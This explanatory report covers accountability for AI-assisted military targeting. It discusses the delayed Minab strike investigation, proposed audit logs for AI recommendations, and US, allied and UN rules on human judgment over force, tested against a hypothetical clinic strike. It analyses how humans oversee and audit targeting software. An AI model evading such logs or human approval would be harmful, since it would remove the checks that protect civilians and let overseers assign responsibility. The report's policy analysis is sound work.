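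A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation replaced the third stage, that the two couldn't run at the same time, and that the later delay came from a need to examine failures going back years. The sources disagreed about whether both could proceed. The official has a point about independence, because the agency's own database contained the mistake and the agency should not make the final judgment on how it got there. But its analysts could have supplied evidence for the investigating general to test, and it makes little sense to collect less evidence than normal after an unusual strike.

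One source gave a less flattering explanation, that leaders at the Pentagon and Central Command didn't want to repeat what had happened a year earlier. A third-stage assessment had then found that US strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, contradicting President Trump, and the agency's director later lost his job. This is one anonymous person's account of other people's motives, but the firing alone would give an analyst reason to hesitate before volunteering a review.

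The arrangement was also flawed because Central Command received the report and held on to it, even though the investigating general came from outside the command. If senior commanders there bypassed the warnings, the command was in effect deciding when the public would learn about its own conduct.

#### Has the report appeared?

In mid-October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the November 3 congressional elections. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a small outlet's summary of that story, adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Pentagon has published it.

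A full account could reveal how the United States gathers intelligence on Iran, which would justify redacting the report but would not explain why an election should determine its release date. The military released a redacted report on the Kunduz hospital within seven months of the attack, and more than nine months have passed since the Minab strike. When asked in July whether he would release the findings, Trump replied, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

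### What an AI-supported chain has to record

An investigator can only reconstruct a decision if the system kept the evidence. The Pentagon could not even determine whether AI had played a part in some of its 2024 strikes in Iraq, so this can't be taken for granted. For each recommendation that reaches an approver, the log should contain at least the following:

| What to record | What it would settle in the bakery case |
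|---|---|
| Inputs: every image, report and database entry used | Whether the software relied only on vans and crates |
| Date of each input, separate from the date someone loaded it | Whether a fresh-looking summary rested on old pictures |
| Model version, threshold and other settings, and who last changed them | Whether someone had loosened the settings that week |
| The recommendation exactly as shown, with its score | Whether "91 percent" appeared without an error rate |
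| Warnings shown, who overrode them and why | Whether anyone had a specific reason to doubt the target |
| Each reviewer's name, what they opened and for how long | That the major never opened the recent image |
| The decision, its stated reasons and any later changes | Whether the colonel relied on anything except the summary |

Investigators need a saved copy of the exact output as well as the version number, because rerunning the model later may give a different answer, especially if it is a language model, and the live data will have changed.

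Review times are most useful when compared with the approver's usual pace and with other approvers' times. If the colonel normally spent 20 minutes on a target like the bakery and asked for recent imagery, but gave this one two minutes, that points to his own lapse. If he and every other approver on that shift spent two minutes per target because 200 were waiting, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the pace. Without a log, the colonel would give the same account in either case, and an investigator would have little way of knowing which had happened.

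Similarly, if 900 of 1,000 targets in Iran carried an alert about old data and commanders overrode them all, overriding the alert on the school was routine. If only 30 targets carried one, overriding it looks much more like a deliberate gamble.

Logs can also be misleading. A file may be open for ten minutes while its reader is on the phone, and officers who know that someone is timing them may click on every image without looking, so investigators would still have to interview people. Nobody should have to type reasons for an urgent strike while troops are under fire. Software can save the video, messages and settings automatically, and the approver can explain the decision afterwards.

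The people whose decisions the record documents should not be able to edit or delete it, and neither should the company that built the software, which may have reasons to blame the user. A copy could go automatically to an inspector general outside the chain of command, so that a commander under investigation could not decide who sees it. Most of the record could stay classified to keep it from enemies.

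## Rules that say where a human must decide

If investigators mostly penalize people who broke a clear procedure, accountability depends heavily on how the official rules describe the human's part in an attack. Governments, legislators and diplomats have produced many formulas for it, such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control". These similar-sounding formulas apply to different steps in the targeting chain, and several don't cover software like Maven.

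Suppose a building that housed a militia's radio station six years ago is now a clinic. Targeting software nominates it based on the old record. An officer with engagement authority sees a name, a score of 94 percent and a low damage estimate, but not the date of the record, and approves the strike after three minutes. A crew launches a guided missile, which hits the building exactly where they aimed.

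### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US rule is a directive first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This rule concerns design, so it mainly governs the first approval point. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off or request operator input. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the environment can require a new review. The directive has no similar provision for lowering a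 threshold in targeting software.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, don't need the senior review. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

A weapon's category depends on how the military intends to use it. Just Security notes that US forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they are capable of full autonomy. These weapons can skip the senior review because a person chooses each target, so that person needs good grounds for the choice. In the clinic case, the missile attacked the building the officer had selected, so it worked as intended under the directive.

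The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack. It explains how to get approval for autonomous weapons, which need no such person. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* nevertheless cited the directive for the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, was closer to the text when he told The Washington Times (2024) that he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision.

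### Why Maven falls outside it

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which has an odd result. It applies to a weapon's built-in software that finds possible targets and points them out to the operator. But if a laptop at headquarters does the same job and an officer then sends the coordinates to a missile crew, the directive applies to the missile and not to the laptop.

The directive requires weapons to have data sources that the relevant staff can understand and audit. A targeting system that met this requirement should at least have let the officer approving the clinic as a target see that the record was six years old.

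Maven is still subject to the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI. Those principles, which the directive reproduces, require personnel to use appropriate "judgment and care" and to remain responsible for the AI they use. But according to CNN, the law places no explicit limits on where in the chain forces may use AI, beyond making commanders responsible for lethal decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "we follow the law and humans make decisions," though it would also be true of the clinic strike that humans made decisions.

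Critics have long considered the directive too weak even for the weapons it covers. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the accountability problems of autonomous weapons. Oliverio reported that critics' concerns at the September 2026 hearing on military AI also extended beyond weapons that select and engage targets themselves.

### The 2026 memorandum and the new targeting doctrine

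On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and review it every year. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the update should ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and should fit a wider policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, and the 2023 text applies until it does.

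Shortly after the order, Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggested that the update might relax the standard for lower-risk uses but keep the human-in-the-loop requirement for lethal systems. The directive contains no such requirement, so the Pentagon would have to add one.

In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations and by autonomous weapons. He also asked which civilian-protection staff were assigned to the risks of decision-support systems, and he requested answers by June 26. About a week after he sent the letter, NOTUS reported that he had received no reply. The Pentagon could bring decision-support systems under the directive, but it would have to widen the directive's scope beyond weapons.

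Other parts of the memorandum may matter more for Maven. The White House ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems, also within 90 days, which could cover targeting software. It also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the subject and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. This restriction was one of the few US rules on AI tied to a particular step in the targeting chain.

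The new memorandum's accountability section covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. Commanders remain "responsible and accountable" for meeting those obligations, but none of them concerns verifying targets, such as checking whether a building is a clinic.

The Pentagon also approved a new, unpublished version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. Under the existing procedures, a person starts each action, whereas the new doctrine envisages AI starting some steps itself under a person's supervision. A defense official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools don't select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders still make the decisions on using force.

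The official's assurance could hold even if the chain changed greatly at an earlier stage. Software might find the old radio station in a database and begin preparing it as a target before anyone had asked about it. The work would continue unless a supervisor stopped it, much as it does with a weapon in automatic mode. The danger is smaller than with automatic fire because an officer still has to approve the strike. But the chain may lose an analyst who would have had to decide whether the building was worth examining, and who might have noticed the ambulances outside.

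### What Congress has proposed

The House and Senate armed services committees both put rules on AI targeting into their drafts of the fiscal year 2027 defense authorization bill.

The House draft addresses the gap in the directive. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. It lists planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage. This would clearly cover Maven and most of the chain between the target list and the final decision.

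Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the proposal a "big change". He pointed out that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also supported oversight, but thought it would be hard to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the software improves. The House text's main weakness is that it leaves the content of the guidelines to the Pentagon, which could require an independent check of every record or just repeat that personnel should use appropriate judgment.

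The Senate draft is more detailed and stricter than the directive about the human's role. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", whereas the directive requires only that a weapon's design allow for such judgment. An officer who approves everything in seconds could satisfy the directive's wording but not the Senate draft's.

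The systems covered would also need:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would turn the directive's review process into law, set up a repository for failures and near misses, and prohibit using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS notes that the draft does not describe those levels in detail. The committee otherwise supported the technology and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it. The Pentagon's budget request would cut by two-thirds the funding for the testing office that would help enforce the rules.

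#### Senator Kelly's provision

The Senate text largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly wanted the law to require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. The committee's version would require the military to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise that responsibility.

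O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that the provision would effectively override Trump's memorandum by preventing the removal of humans from the chain. This claim seems too strong because the reported wording doesn't require a person to approve each target, and a commander who activated an autonomous weapon could be described as ultimately responsible for everything it hit.

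The phrase could even make things worse for the officer in the clinic case, who might bear ultimate responsibility for a date that nobody had shown him. A better reading is that the law requires systems to *enable* people to exercise responsibility, in which case a screen that hides the age of its data arguably violates it. Congress could settle this by listing what an approver must be able to see.

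The Senate committee sent the bill to the full chamber by 18 votes to 9 in June. Kelly voted against it even though it included his provision, citing its cost of $1.15 trillion and the administration's lack of transparency. The House and Senate provisions were both still committee drafts in early summer. Either can become law only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

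### Allied and international formulas

A British Ministry of Defence policy of November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove. An earlier British document refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, first adopted in 2021, call for appropriate judgment and care and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply". All three cover military AI in general, including targeting software, but don't name a step at which a person must decide.

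Australia has described its approach as a system of control. Officials build in human control at many stages, including design, legal review, training, rules of engagement and targeting. An advantage is that this covers every approval point. But in the clinic case, all these controls might be in place and still depend on the same outdated record.

Israel has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Its diplomats argue that existing law is sufficient and that human judgment will apply throughout a weapon's life. The Israeli army's stated targeting procedure is much more specific. It requires an analyst to examine the evidence independently before officers approve the target and the strike. As written, it is the most demanding rule in this section for an AI-nominated target. But it achieves little if commanders don't enforce it, as officers' accounts of 20-second reviews in Gaza show.

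The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The Declaration is not legally binding. It expressly includes decision-support systems, and endorsing states agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and guard against automation bias. Such training might have prompted the clinic officer to ask how old the record was, but the Declaration doesn't entitle him to an answer before he approves.

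#### The Red Cross and the UN talks

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict, and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons it wants limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene. These proposals cover delegation and abort in more detail than the national formulas do. The organization has argued separately that decision-support software should assist human judgment in targeting, not replace it.

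States discuss autonomous weapons in a group of governmental experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's draft text uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to start negotiating on the basis of that draft. The group's mandate called for a report to the Convention's review conference in 2026. Members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

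Even a treaty based on the draft would probably not apply to the clinic strike. The draft concerns weapons that identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. In this case, an officer chose the target and a crew fired the missile. UN discussions on military AI in general, which would include targeting software, are at an earlier stage.

### The clinic under each formula

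| Formula | Approval points it mainly governs | Would approving the clinic breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | System and settings, for weapons only | No |
| House draft | Target list to final decision | Depends on the guidelines the Pentagon writes |
| Senate draft | System and settings, final decision, abort | Arguably, if three minutes without a date isn't "appropriate" judgment |
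| Britain and NATO | None in particular | Arguably, for the same reason |
| Australia's system of control | All those before the strike | Only if someone skipped a required check |
| The Israeli army's stated procedure | Target list and final decision | Yes, unless an analyst examined independent evidence |
| Political Declaration | Training of users and approvers | No, if the officer had been trained |
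| Red Cross proposals and UN draft | Settings, delegation and abort, for autonomous weapons | No, because they don't apply |

The Article 57 duty to verify targets applies in every row, so the officer may have broken the law even where he followed the formula. A good formula would specify in advance what verification requires. Most of these don't, and they give even less guidance about the people who kept the old record or built the software that used it. The technology scholar Kevin Baker wrote of Minab that people failed to update a database and "other people built a system fast enough ..." (quoted by O'Shaughnessy and Oyer).

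### A flexible standard or a fixed requirement?

Supporters of flexible wording argue that weapons and situations vary. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, while a planner considering a strike on a radio station has weeks, and a standard of "appropriate" judgment allows for both. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, defends this standard in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*.

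Technology also changes faster than rules do. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on AI may be out of date after six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, said its drafters made it adaptable to new technologies for this reason. He was not very worried about the revision because he expects the military to want reliable weapons, but he still thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law.

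A flexible standard can also cover mistakes that no rule-maker foresaw. Suppose a rule in 1999 had required reviewers to check a recent satellite image before every strike. They could have followed it and still approved the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because the images did not show what the building was. A duty to use good judgment would have covered their failure to ask anyone who knew the street.

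The case for fixed requirements is that people under pressure tend to accept less as "appropriate". When a headquarters has a thousand targets to get through in a day, three minutes per target can come to seem appropriate because everyone else takes three minutes. If the rule had required evidence less than 90 days old for any fixed building, the clinic officer would have known what to ask for.

A paper from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, proposes giving AI more latitude in gathering intelligence and classifying sensor data, but requiring immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets. The proposal, called synthesized command, also includes inspectable decision paths and continuous monitoring of the system's accuracy.

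This is much clearer than "appropriate levels", but the clinic shows that requiring approval at a named step isn't enough. The mistake came from the intelligence, where the software would have more latitude. A human did approve both the target and the strike, based on what was on his screen. The rule would have helped only if it had required him to consider the age of the record or some evidence from outside it.

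The two approaches can be combined. A rule could set the minimum information for a type of target and still leave the officer to decide whether the evidence is good enough and whether the strike is worth the risk. For a building, the minimum might be the date of each source and a recent check that doesn't rely on the original record. For a launcher about to fire, it might be live video and a comparison with the no-strike list.

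Any fixed minimum needs an exception for emergencies. Commanders should count how often officers use it, because units can abuse exceptions, as the Talon Anvil strike cell reportedly did with the self-defense exception.
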